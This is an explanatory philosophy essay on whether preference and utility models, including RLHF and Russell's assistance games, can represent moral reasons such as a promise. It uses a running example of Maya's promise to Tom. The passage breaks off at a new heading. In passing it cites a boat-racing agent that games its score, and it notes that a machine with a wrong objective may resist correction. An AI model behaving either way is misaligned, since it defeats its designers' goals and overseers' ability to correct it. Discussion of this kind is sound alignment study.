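# Can preference-satisfaction models represent moral reasons for action?

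## What preferences, utility and moral reasons are

Economists, decision theorists and many AI researchers describe a person as someone who ranks her options and acts to get the one she ranks highest. In this preference-satisfaction model, rational action, or the good that action should promote, consists in satisfying preferences that the theorist takes as given. Much of modern economics is based on it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model can also represent moral reasons, such as a person's reason to keep a promise, or can only reproduce the choices those reasons lead to.

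Maya has promised to help her friend Tom move house on Saturday afternoon. On Thursday, a colleague offers her a ticket to a concert she would love to hear, but it is at the same time as the move. She turns down the ticket and helps Tom move.

On one description, Maya ranked helping Tom above going to the concert and acted on that ranking. The model represents the ranking in the same way whether it came from affection for Tom, dread of a quarrel or enjoyment of lifting furniture. If she had ranked the concert higher, going to it would have been just as rational.

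In the other description, Maya turned up because she had promised Tom she would, and the promise counted in favour of turning up. It would still have counted if she had woken on Saturday wanting only to go to the concert, and she would have wronged Tom by going. Both descriptions predict that Maya turns up. They may be compatible, and much of the dispute is about whether the first can include the second.

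### Three readings of "preference"

A preference is a comparative attitude that ranks one option above another. *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* (Hausman 2012) distinguishes four uses of the word in English. One of them is favouring, as when a hiring policy gives preference to some group, and it implies no ranking in anybody's mind. The other three all matter here.

A preference can be a disposition to choose. In this sense, Maya prefers helping Tom if she helps him when she knows she faces the choice. A preference can also be a matter of what she would enjoy more, in which case she prefers the concert. Or it can be an overall judgement that ranks the options by everything she considers relevant. Hausman calls this a total comparative evaluation and argues that economists mostly do, and should, use the word "preference" this way. He contrasts it with partial rankings, which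 compare options in only one respect. For example, Margaret Thatcher might have objected to state health care on ideological grounds while favouring a stronger National Health Service on political ones. Similarly, Maya ranks the concert higher for music and helping Tom higher for loyalty, and she has to settle between them before she has an overall judgement.

Whether the sentence "Maya kept her promise although she preferred the concert" makes sense depends on what "preference" means. If it means liking, the sentence is an ordinary truth. If it means a disposition to choose, the sentence is close to a contradiction. If it means overall judgement, the sentence says that Maya thought the concert better all things considered and helped Tom anyway, and whether people ever do that is a serious question.

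Until about 1900, economists largely agreed that people seek pleasure and prefer whatever gives them more of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure and that economists should confine themselves to rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preference by choice, with no reference to mental states. Economists call these revealed preferences, but most of them did not fully adopt his approach. Most philosophers and decision theorists now treat preference as a judgement that explains choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), which it could not do if it were only the choice itself.

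### Utility and the representation theorem

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when a person's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if she can compare any two options, and transitive if, whenever she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. If preferences are choices, completeness is automatic, since a person who must choose will choose something. Completeness is much less obvious if preferences are judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone need have a view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty.

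These numbers show only the order of the options. If helping Tom gets 2 and the concert 1, then 100 and 1 would show the same order. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to measure how far apart the options lie. Suppose Maya ranks helping Tom first, the concert second and a Saturday in bed with flu last. We assign 1 to helping Tom and 0 to the flu. We then offer her either the concert for certain or a gamble with some chance of helping Tom and the flu otherwise, and raise that chance until she has no preference between the two. If that happens when the chance is 3/4, the concert's utility is 3/4, because the gamble's expected utility (each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, then added up) is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0. On a scale from 1 to 5, the concert's utility would be 4. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary and doesn't affect the proportions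 between the gaps.

This procedure assumes that Maya weighs gambles by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 representation theorem makes that assumption unnecessary, provided her preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity means that for any best, middling and worst outcome, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as getting the middling one for certain. Independence means, for example, that if she prefers the concert to the flu, she also prefers a coin toss between the concert and helping Tom to a coin toss between the flu and helping Tom. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms has a utility function such that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

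A person with orderly enough preferences can be described as maximizing expected utility. This doesn't mean that she calculates anything or that utility is something she wants. Thoma stresses in *Decision Theory* that the same person may also fit a quite different description, and that the theorem alone gives no reason to think this one captures her actual beliefs and desires. Theorists therefore disagree about what utilities are. Those whom Thoma calls constructivists treat utility as only a convenient summary of preferences. On their view, saying that Maya helped Tom because helping had the higher utility just means that she preferred to help, though the summary may still make her choices more intelligible by representing them all with one function. Realists take utility to be a real psychological quantity, and most of them today think it is the strength of a desire.

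Older realists took utility to be pleasure. Thoma points out that if rationality required Maya to maximize her own pleasure, she could never rationally make a sacrifice to help Tom. The modern theory doesn't have this consequence, because Maya can desire Tom's good as strongly as she likes, and her utility function will reflect that desire. So the common complaint that utility models make everyone selfish doesn't apply to the modern theory.

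Two other features of the formalism bear more directly on morality. First, utilities of this kind do not allow comparisons between people. Maya's function assigns a number to her concert and Tom's assigns a number to his being let down, but the two scales share neither a zero nor a unit, so we cannot tell from the numbers alone whose loss is greater. Second, the theorist has to decide how to describe outcomes. Thoma reports a rule from the philosopher James Joyce, on which a description is incomplete if it omits any circumstance that would change the agent's preference. If Maya cares about keeping her word, "concert" is incomplete and the outcome should read "concert, promise to Tom broken". Much of the case for putting duties into a preference model depends on describing outcomes in this way.

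### Instrumental rationality and reasons

A person is instrumentally rational insofar as she takes suitable means to her ends. Many theorists read expected utility theory as an exact account of this, with the utility function representing her ends. The theory rules out some combinations of preferences, but it does not recommend any end over another. Someone with full information and perfect instrumental rationality could therefore pursue any end, including harm to herself or others, a point that Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, traces to David Hume.

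Some philosophers hold that practical rationality is only instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains why this appears to threaten the authority of morality. If keeping her word serves none of Maya's ends, then on this view she is not irrational to go to the concert. The entry also describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a button will do it. His intention to press it is coherent. A theory that bases what people ought to do on their desires implies that he ought to press it, while a theory that bases it on what is valuable independently of desire does not.

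That disagreement is about normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action, whether or not the agent is moved by them. These reasons can conflict: the concert will be superb, which is a reason for Maya to go, but she made a promise, which is a reason not to. What she ought to do depends on how the two reasons relate. Philosophers usually describe this in terms of weight, though the metaphor may not fit every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) notes that some philosophers think certain moral reasons silence competing reasons instead of outweighing them. If Maya's promise were such a reason, the pleasure of the concert would not count in favour of going at all.

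A motivating reason is the consideration for which an agent acts. It is often also a normative reason, but the encyclopedia's example of a tax on sugary drinks shows that the two can differ. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a reason for a finance minister to introduce it, but a corrupt minister introduces it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. A motivating reason can also correspond to no fact at all, as when Othello kills Desdemona for an infidelity that never took place. The fact that he believes she was unfaithful explains the killing, but that fact is neither a normative reason for it nor his motivating reason.

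A moral reason is a normative reason that comes from what we owe to others. Maya's promise is one, and Tom's need would be another if he had a bad back and nobody else to ask.

### What a model may be asked to represent

Given these definitions, asking whether a preference model can represent moral reasons involves several separate questions, and an answer to one may not apply to the others.

A theorist may want the model to represent *which acts* an agent chooses, or which acts morality requires of her. If Maya goes to the concert after all, a model of her choices has to rank the concert higher, but a model of what she ought to do doesn't change. Either model succeeds if its ranking picks out the acts it is meant to represent.

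Representing *why* an act is required is harder. A ranking could put helping Tom above the concert, and get every similar case right, without representing the promise as the ground of the duty, just as the answer key in a mathematics textbook gives correct results without proofs.

Agents who make the same choice can differ in *what moves them*. Suppose that Maya helps Tom move because she promised, Mia helps because Tom's sister is her boss and would hear of it, and Mara helps because she is curious about the new house. A utility function that ranks helping above the concert fits all three. More observation would distinguish them to some extent. For example, Mia will take the ticket when Tom's sister changes jobs. A defender of preference models can therefore reply that motives show up in choices once the model covers enough situations, including hypothetical ones. A critic will answer that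 such a pattern of choices is only evidence of a motive, much as the minister's accounts are only evidence of her corruption.

### How AI systems learn preferences

The same questions arise for machines, because many AI systems learn what to do from human choices. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize the total reward it receives over time. The reward function assigns rewards to states and actions, so it serves as a utility function. Writing a good one by hand is hard. Gabriel cites a boat-racing game in which a system trained to maximize its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Researchers therefore often infer the reward function from people's behavior or stated preferences. This is the core of preference-based alignment, which aims to make AI systems act well by having them learn and satisfy human preferences. The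 computer scientist Stuart Russell set out an influential version of this approach in three principles.

People are not consistent, so the inference needs a model of noisy choice. The most common one, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out in the course of criticizing this whole approach, makes the probability of a choice *c* proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

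P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the expected utility of *c*, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she chooses the best option approaches 1.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, applies the formula to pairs. Imagine that Maya asks a chatbot how to get out of helping Tom. Answer A suggests that she tell him about the ticket and ask whether he can manage without her. Answer B drafts a story about a sick aunt. If A has utility 2, B has utility 1 and β is 1, the probability that a human rater picks A is

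exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73.

With β at 5, the probability of choosing the option with the higher utility would be above 0.99. Only the gap between the utilities matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same result as 2 and 1. In training, developers do the calculation in reverse and infer the gap from raters' votes. If 73 out of 100 raters pick A, a gap of about 1 fits best when β is 1. Developers fit a reward function to many thousands of such comparisons and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly on it.

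A vote for A doesn't record the rater's reasons. One rater may think it wrong to lie to a friend, another may find the aunt implausible, and a third may be following instructions to reward honesty. Each of their votes adds the same amount to the gap. The method is designed to capture which answers people choose, and any information about why they choose them reaches the system only indirectly, through patterns across many comparisons.

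Even inferring preferences from choices requires an assumption that the choices do not supply. If β and every utility in the formula change sign, the probabilities stay the same. Maya's behaviour therefore fits a woman who dependably pursues what she wants least as well as it fits one who mostly gets what she wants. Nobody believes that Maya pursues what she wants least, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring simpler models does not rule this out either. Researchers rule it out by assuming from the start that people are roughly rational.

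These assumptions are widespread. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% used some form of utility maximization, and 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. The researchers drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, mostly on learning from human feedback. The high share of utility maximization is therefore unsurprising, and the figures describe that line of research better than the whole field. The sampling doesn't explain the missing definitions as easily, since the researchers kept only papers for which values were a central concern.

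## The view that preferences can include duties

A utility function can reflect Maya's concern for her duties just as it can reflect her concern for Tom. She can prefer a Saturday on which she keeps her word to one on which she breaks it. Defenders of preference models rely on this wide sense of "preference", which covers whatever a person cares about, including other people's good and her own obligations. If they are right, Maya can have come because she had promised and still have done what she preferred, since her promise explains why she preferred it.

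### Caring about more than one's own good

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, argues against the older view that people do everything for their own happiness. Parents who make sacrifices for their children may enjoy making them, but they mainly want the children to do well. A football supporter is pleased when her team wins because she already wanted it to win. Likewise, Maya would not feel relief on Saturday evening unless she had already cared about keeping her word, so a wish for relief cannot explain why she cared. Harsanyi adds that people want what they prefer to actually happen. If Maya wants Tom to have help, a false belief that he had managed without her would not satisfy that preference, however comfortable it made her.

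Hausman makes a similar point about interests. A voter can prefer that one party win the Senate while rightly believing that the result will not affect her own life.

Hausman's case for counting moral considerations as part of preference rests on how economists predict and explain choices, which is by appeal to a person's preferences, her beliefs and the options open to her. Suppose that an economist leaves promises out of Maya's ranking. The concert then comes first, and because Maya knows that she can have the ticket, the economist predicts that she will go. She helps Tom instead, and the ranking cannot explain her choice because it omits the promise. Hausman concludes that preferences have to be total, meaning that anything other than beliefs and constraints can affect a choice only by changing the ranking. Maya's promise therefore helps to form her preference and does not compete with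 it. *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (Hausman 2005) defends this view against Amartya Sen's proposal to recognize several kinds of preference.

In everyday speech, people often treat a promise as separate from their preferences ("I'd prefer the concert, but I promised"). Hausman accepts that economists have revised this everyday notion of preference, and he thinks that is acceptable as long as they say so. He also accepts that total rankings are useful for predicting choices but a poor tool for understanding how people deliberate.

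Game theorists have their own reason to include every motive in the preference ranking. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. For example, the players might get 3 dollars each if both cooperate and 1 dollar each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Many people cooperate in experiments like this. Suppose a player ranks betraying a cooperator as being as bad as losing 3 dollars. Lone defection is then worth 2 dollars to her and mutual cooperation 3, so she cooperates if she expects the other player to. With these payoffs, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Lehtinen (2013), in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, agrees with Hausman that payoffs should include every consideration that could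 move the players, because otherwise the analysis of the game goes wrong. He is less sure that commitments always belong in the preferences, and suggests that theorists might sometimes put them elsewhere in the model, such as among the constraints.

Erik Angner disputes the definition. In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), he argues that preferences in economics are not judgements about what is better, all things considered, and that economists need no explicit definition of them. He worries partly that nobody does the enormous amount of weighing that a complete ranking seems to require. Hausman replies that a total ranking need not be careful and can even rest on a whim, as long as it includes everything that influences the choice. This reply saves the definition but limits what we can infer from a ranking. If Maya's ranking can rest on a whim, the fact that she ranks helping Tom first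 does not show that she has considered her promise at all.

*Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*, a blog essay, argues that if the choices we agree are moral satisfy some simple consistency conditions, they imply a set of preferences, and that these preferences exactly describe our concepts of the good and of justice. Such choices do imply preferences, because the representation theorem applies to any consistent ranking, whatever produced it. But for the same reason, the theorem gives little support to the claim that those preferences describe our moral concepts. A person who kept every promise because she believed God had commanded it would also have a consistent ranking, and she would deny that her preferences made promise-breaking wrong.

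### Harsanyi's ethical preferences

Hausman's account combines moral considerations with all others in a single ranking, whereas Harsanyi gave them a separate one. In work going back to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he distinguished a person's subjective preferences, which guide her everyday choices, from her ethical preferences, which express her moral judgements. He later called them personal and moral preferences. Personal preferences usually give more weight to oneself, one's family and one's friends than to strangers, though they need not be selfish, while moral preferences give everyone's interests the same weight.

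Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, illustrates the difference between a personal preference and a moral judgement with a millionaire who prefers capitalism to socialism because he is rich under capitalism and would be a badly paid official under socialism. His preference may be reasonable, but nobody would call it a moral judgement. It would become one if he chose between the two systems on the assumption that he had the same chance of ending up in any position in either society. He has to try to disregard who he is, though he doesn't have to forget it.

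Suppose that a society has *n* members and that U₁ to Uₙ are their utilities under some arrangement. Someone with an equal chance of being each of them has a probability of 1/*n* of getting each utility. If she maximizes expected utility, she ranks arrangements by

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n,

which is the average utility. Harsanyi concludes that a rational person who judges morally will be a utilitarian. John Rawls started from a very similar thought experiment and reached a different conclusion, because he had the chooser look only at the worst position she might occupy. Harsanyi considered that rule irrational.

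The average makes sense only if we can compare Maya's utility with Tom's, and we cannot do that with von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities alone. Harsanyi proposes that Maya use imaginative empathy, picturing herself in Tom's place, with his tastes and upbringing, and estimating how much the outcome would matter to her then. This assumes that people react to things in much the same way once we have allowed for such differences. Harsanyi admits that nobody can test this assumption directly, but he points out that we already rely on it when we take other people to have feelings at all.

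He also reached much the same formula without the thought experiment, using three assumptions. The first is that everyone's personal preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the second is that one observer's moral preferences satisfy them too. The third is that the observer morally prefers A to B if at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A. It follows mathematically that the observer ranks arrangements by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with all the weights positive. If she must also treat people alike, the weights are equal. The result is attractive because its assumptions look weak, but the third already makes the observer's moral judgements depend on what people prefer.

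Maya's case shows why Harsanyi applied the average to rules. Suppose that, on a common scale, the concert is worth 10 to Maya and helping is worth 5, while Tom gets 6 if she helps him and 2 if she doesn't. The average is 6 if she goes to the concert and 5.5 if she helps. If she judged this one Saturday by itself, she would morally prefer to break her promise. Harsanyi instead has her compare general rules, assuming that everybody knows which rule is in force. If the rule let people break promises whenever doing so did slightly more good, Tom could not plan his move around Maya's promise, and people would be reluctant to do useful things for others in return for promised rewards. People can rely on one another if the rule makes promises binding except where keeping them would cause excessive hardship. The average is higher under that rule, so Maya morally prefers it, and it requires her to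 help Tom.

Maya's judgement "I ought to help Tom" is therefore a preference, formed as if she might turn out to be Tom or anyone else who depends on a promise. Harsanyi says moral preferences may have little influence on what people do from day to day. So Maya could sincerely prefer, in this sense, to help Tom, yet go to the concert because her personal preferences were stronger. Hausman's single ranking would then put the concert first. Both accounts allow preferences to include duties, but Hausman's ranking is meant to predict what Maya does on Saturday, while Harsanyi's moral ranking is meant to show what she ought to do.

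Harsanyi did not think that reason alone could make anybody adopt the impartial point of view. He thought he could prove only that if you want to act as an impartial and sympathetic observer would approve, you should keep your promise. Someone who doesn't want that makes no mistake in reasoning by ignoring that conclusion. He also thought his theory left out some duties, above all the duty to be honest with oneself, which he thought held whether or not it benefited society.

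### Reasons that depend on desires

Many philosophers find Harsanyi's condition unsatisfying because they think Maya has a reason to keep her promise whether or not she wants an impartial observer's approval. Humeans, who follow David Hume in connecting reasons to desires, reply that a reason unconnected to anything a person cares about would not motivate her.

Bernard Williams gave the best-known modern argument for such a connection in his essay *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motivations she already has. He counted not just cravings but also loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to value things as motivations, so his list is about as broad as the wide sense of preference. He also allowed deliberation to correct mistakes, so a man who wants a gin and tonic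 has no reason to drink what is in his glass if, unknown to him, it is petrol.

On this view, Maya has a reason to help Tom because she can reason her way to helping him from their friendship and her dislike of letting people down. She might not feel like it on Saturday morning, but if she thought about Tom waiting beside a van he can't load alone, she would see that something she cares about was at stake, which is enough to give her a reason. If Maya cared nothing for Tom, her word or her reputation, and no further information or reflection would change that, Williams would say that she had no reason to help. We might be right to call her selfish or treacherous, but we couldn't truthfully tell her that she was overlooking a reason.

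Williams argues that a reason must be something a person could act on, and so something that could explain her action. A fact that could never motivate Maya, however well she deliberated, could not explain anything she did. His conclusion depends on whether deliberation can give someone a new motivation that does not derive from her old ones, and Williams saw no way it could. Anyone who thinks a person can come to care about promises simply by recognizing that they bind her will reject his conclusion.

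Williams's view makes moral reasons depend on the person, and several philosophers have drawn sweeping conclusions about morality from that kind of dependence. Mark Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, traces one such argument to J. L. Mackie, who concluded that moral claims are false, and another to Gilbert Harman, who concluded that they are relative to the people they apply to. Philippa Foot held that moral norms can apply to someone who has no reason to follow them. Schroeder thinks a Humean can avoid all three conclusions.

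Schroeder starts with two men deciding whether to go to a party. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it. The fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and a reason for Bradley to stay away, and their desires explain the difference. Schroeder thinks all reasons depend on desires in some such way. In his book *Slaves of the Passions*, he argues that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if the fact helps explain why doing it would promote something she desires. An act promotes a desire if it makes the desire's fulfilment more likely.

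For Maya, the fact might be that she promised, and the desire might be that Tom can rely on her. The promise helps explain why turning up would promote what she desires, so the promise is her reason. Her desire is a background condition, which must be present for the promise to count as a reason but isn't part of that reason. Schroeder compares this to the conditions someone must meet to be president of the United States, which are not parts of the president. With this distinction, Humeans can answer the common complaint that their view makes Maya think about herself ("I promised, and I happen to want to keep promises") when a good friend would think about the promise and Tom.

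According to the review of *Slaves of the Passions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder avoids the question of what reason a person has to promote her desires by making desire part of the analysis of what a reason is. He therefore does not need a further reason, which no desire could explain, for promoting desires.

Schroeder points out that several desires can support the same reason, which suggests how a theory like this could produce reasons that everyone shares. Susan wants coffee and also wants to discuss an idea, and philosophers gather where there is coffee. Both desires make the fact that there is coffee in the lounge a reason for her to go there, and it would still be a reason if she lost either one. Many desires likewise support Maya's reason to keep her promise. She wants Tom to be able to rely on her, she wants people to believe her next promise, and she would like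 to borrow his van in the spring. If *every* possible desire supported some reason, everyone would have that reason whatever they wanted, and it would not depend on any particular desire.

This is more plausible if even a slight contribution to a desire is enough for a reason. Schroeder imagines a driver who wants to be home by six and can choose between three routes. One will get her there in time, another might, and a scenic route certainly won't. Even if the uncertain route has only a one per cent chance of getting her home in time, it serves her desire better than the scenic one. He thinks acting morally might contribute at least that much to nearly any desire a person could have.

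A one per cent chance of being home by six is a weak reason to act, but the reason not to betray a friend should be strong, and strong for everybody. Schroeder therefore rejects the assumption that a reason's weight depends on how strong the desire is and how well the act promotes it. He says one reason is weightier than another if it *ought* to carry more weight in deliberation. On this view, someone could have a strong reason to keep a promise even if keeping it barely serves their desires.

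Separating weight from desire also helps with the opposite problem, that Humeans recognize too many reasons. Schroeder's Aunt Margaret wants to recreate on Mars a picture from a Martha Stewart catalogue, so his view implies that she has a reason to build a spacecraft in her garden. He accepts this but says that the reason is extremely weak. He thinks the claim sounds false because telling people that they have a reason usually implies that it is worth considering. For example, you have a reason to eat your car, because it contains your daily allowance of iron, but it would be odd to say so.

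Schroeder's critics have concentrated on the shared reasons. McPherson, in *Hypotheticalism*, notes that Schroeder takes another person's need for help to be a reason for anyone, whatever their interests, and that his account of weight relies on reasons that everyone has, so it fails if they do. Evers, in *Humean agent-neutral reasons?*, argues that Schroeder's attempt to explain such reasons fails. Schroeder himself says that his claim about nearly any desire needs a great deal more defence, and it is hard to see how he would defend it in some cases. Suppose Maya is leaving for another continent on Sunday, will never hear from Tom again and wants nothing except to hear this one concert. Helping Tom would make her only desire less likely to be fulfilled. A Humean can show that the promise is a reason for Maya as first described, and for most people like her, but cannot yet show that it is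 a reason for Maya in this case.

### Russell's assistance game

Stuart Russell uses preferences in a more limited way. He objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it does whatever achieves that objective best. People rarely manage to state everything they want, and a capable machine with the wrong objective may resist correction. His replacement rests on three principles from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which he repeats in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

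In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) uses "preferences" to mean something close to a total ranking. He describes them as preferences among lotteries over complete futures, so they can cover anything that distinguishes one possible future from another, including a broken promise. His notion of behaviour is equally broad and includes requests, commands, inaction and even social institutions.

An assistance game is a mathematical model of the principles. Its two players, a human and a machine, receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's preferences. In the basic version, only the human knows those preferences. Suppose Maya has a digital assistant that answers invitations for her, and her colleague's offer of a ticket arrives while she is at work.

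1. The assistant considers two possibilities. Either Maya puts promises first, in which case accepting the ticket is worth −4 to her, or she puts music first, in which case it is worth 2. Declining is worth 0 either way. At the outset the assistant gives each possibility a probability of 1/2.

2. It looks at what she has done. Last month she turned down a dinner invitation because she had promised to visit her aunt. Say that she would do this with probability 0.9 if she puts promises first and 0.3 if she puts music first. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she puts promises first rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

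3. It compares its options. Accepting has an expected value of 0.75 × (−4) + 0.25 × 2 = −2.5, and declining has a value of 0. If it asks her, she will say no in the first case and yes in the second, which gives 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. So it asks, unless the interruption would cost her more than 0.5.

Maya can also act to teach the assistant. She might tell it that Tom comes first this weekend, or turn down a trivial invitation just to demonstrate this. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers a reward function by observing someone's behaviour, the person acts as if the system were not learning from her.

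By the same arithmetic, the assistant has an incentive to let Maya switch it off. If it has begun to accept the ticket and she reaches for the switch, she will press it only if accepting is bad for her. Letting her decide is worth 0.5, and preventing her is worth −2.5. In general, a machine that is uncertain about a person's preferences never expects to lose by leaving the decision to her, provided that she knows what she prefers and acts on it. If it were certain of her preferences, it would have nothing to gain from her decision. The condition that she knows and acts on her preferences is a demanding one, because people make mistakes. Russell observes that a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational might conclude from a chess player's blunder that he wanted to lose.

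Russell deliberately talks about preferences rather than values. When the editor Nathan Gardels wrote that humanity has no single set of values to align AI with, Russell replied that nobody he knew in the field was trying to install one. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* includes this exchange and a passage from Russell's book. In the passage, Russell writes that values ordinarily means what people use to resolve moral dilemmas, while in economics and AI "value" means roughly utility and applies to anything "from pizza to paradise". He means the technical sense, and thinks "preferences" carries fewer assumptions about morality. He wants a machine to predict which life each person would prefer and to treat its predictions as uncertain.

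His proposal is about keeping control of machines, and he denies that it aims to give them ethics. Moral dilemmas have good arguments on both sides, he says, and machines could get most of them wrong without catastrophe. The ranking only has to include enough of what people care about for a machine to serve them safely, so it does not have to capture why promises bind.

Maya's assistant shows how much this leaves out. It treats her promise to Tom as evidence of what she wants. If she tells it on Friday that she would rather hear the concert, the evidence has changed and it accepts the ticket. In the two-player game, it takes account of Tom's disappointment only as far as Maya does. Russell's first principle refers to human preferences in general, so a fuller version would count Tom's as well. Russell lists how to combine different people's preferences among the open problems. In his reply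 to Gardels, he considers a machine that adds up everyone's utilities. He then says that your right to life always outweighs another person's religious belief that requires killing you, and that this limits the weight we could give to such beliefs. That limit is a moral judgement about how much a preference should count, and Russell does not derive it from anyone's preferences.

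## The Kantian view that moral reasons do not depend on preferences

Humeans have trouble showing that Maya's promise gives her a reason to help Tom if all she wants is to hear the concert. Immanuel Kant held in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that people ought to keep their promises regardless of what they want, so we don't need to find a desire that explains why Maya should keep hers. Kantians accept that people often act on their preferences, but deny that moral reasons get their force from preferences, even in the wide sense of the word.

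### Hypothetical and categorical imperatives

For Kant, an imperative is a claim about what someone ought to do. He thought a perfectly good being would have no use for the word "ought", since it would do what reason requires anyway. People can see what reason requires and still not do it, so for them the requirement is a command.

A hypothetical imperative presents an act as a means to some end. If Maya wants a seat near the stage, she ought to arrive early. The end need not be a good one. Kant observes that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's instructions for killing him may serve their purposes equally well. Maya can escape a hypothetical imperative by giving up its end, so if she stops caring where she sits, she no longer has to arrive early. A categorical imperative requires an act without reference to any further end, so she can't escape it this way.

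The wording of an imperative doesn't settle which kind it is. "Never make a false promise" is hypothetical if it means "or you will ruin your credit", even though it looks unconditional. "If you have promised, turn up" contains an "if", but the condition is what Maya has done, not what she wants. An imperative that depends on a desire is hypothetical even if everyone has that desire. Kant thought that all human beings want to be happy, yet he classed advice on how to be happy as hypothetical. Schroeder's hope that nearly any desire might support a reason to act morally therefore falls short of what Kant wanted, because desires would still be what made the promise a reason to act.

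Kant thought that all duties come from a single categorical imperative: act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle a person acts on. His best-known example is a man whose maxim is to borrow money when he needs it and promise to repay it, though he knows he never can.

1. The man knows that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay.
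2. He imagines a world in which everyone who needs money makes such promises.
3. In that world nobody would believe them. People would laugh at his promise, and it would get him nothing.
4. He therefore cannot consistently will both his maxim and the universal law. His plan works only if people believe promises, and they would not believe them if everyone acted as he does.

Kant separates the question of whether a false promise is wrong from the question of whether it is prudent. A lie can get a man into worse trouble than it gets him out of, but Kant thinks it is wrong even when it benefits him. His test also differs from Harsanyi's comparison of rules, although both involve imagining that everyone broke promises. Harsanyi compares how well the rules satisfy people's preferences on average, whereas Kant asks whether the maxim could still serve its purpose if everybody acted on it. How badly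 the man needs the money makes no difference to Kant's test.

Maya's case is harder, because she meant her promise when she made it. If everyone dropped their promises whenever something more enjoyable came up, people would stop relying on promises, but Maya could still go to the concert, so her maxim doesn't obviously defeat itself as the borrower's does. A Kantian can appeal instead to Kant's claim that whenever people break a duty, they want others to keep following the rule while they make an exception for themselves, just this once. Maya presumably wants her friends to go on keeping their promises to her.

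Kant has a similar argument for helping others. He admits that the human race could survive in a world where nobody helped anybody. But he argues that a person could not will such a world, because she would sometimes need help and would have deprived herself of it. This argument seems to depend on desires, since someone hardy enough to want no help might will that world. A Kantian can answer that anyone who pursues ends may need help with them, whatever the ends are.

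### The shopkeeper and the philanthropist

Kant's shopkeeper charges everyone, including children, the same price because it is good for business. Kant concludes that he acts in conformity with duty but not *from* duty, nor out of affection for his customers. Mia, who helps Tom move because his sister is her boss, is in the same position. Kant's example is meant to show that people can do what duty requires, even reliably, without acting from duty.

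That is easy to see in the shopkeeper's case, because he has no direct wish to be fair, but harder to see when someone enjoys doing the right thing. Kant describes a philanthropist who delights in making others happy. His kindness deserves praise and encouragement, Kant says, but it has no moral worth. Kant compares it to a love of honour, which does good only when it happens to be directed at something good. Then grief overwhelms the man, and other people's troubles no longer move him. If he rouses himself and helps them anyway, only because it is his duty, his action has moral worth for the first time. Kant says the same of a man who is cold by temperament and helps from duty.

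Kant removes the man's sympathy to see whether anything else could move him to act. The examples are meant to show that the thought "I ought to" can be enough to make someone act, and that an act's moral worth depends on the principle behind it, not on what it achieves. They don't support reading Kant as advising us to help people without liking them, and his argument doesn't need that advice. Philosophers still debate what to say about people who act from sympathy and duty together.

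Kant admits that no such example can prove that anyone has ever acted from duty alone, since hidden self-love may always have motivated the action. A defender of preference models can also reply that by "inclination" Kant means a desire that depends on feeling, while Hausman's total ranking includes everything that influences a choice. The grieving man has no inclination to help, but he does help, so in Hausman's sense he prefers to help.

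Kant could accept this. He even allows that acting from duty involves a feeling, which he calls respect, but he thinks reason produces it when we recognize that the moral law binds us. The remaining dispute is whether the grieving man helps because he already had a desire to do his duty, or wants to help because he sees that it is his duty.

### Nagel on motivated desires

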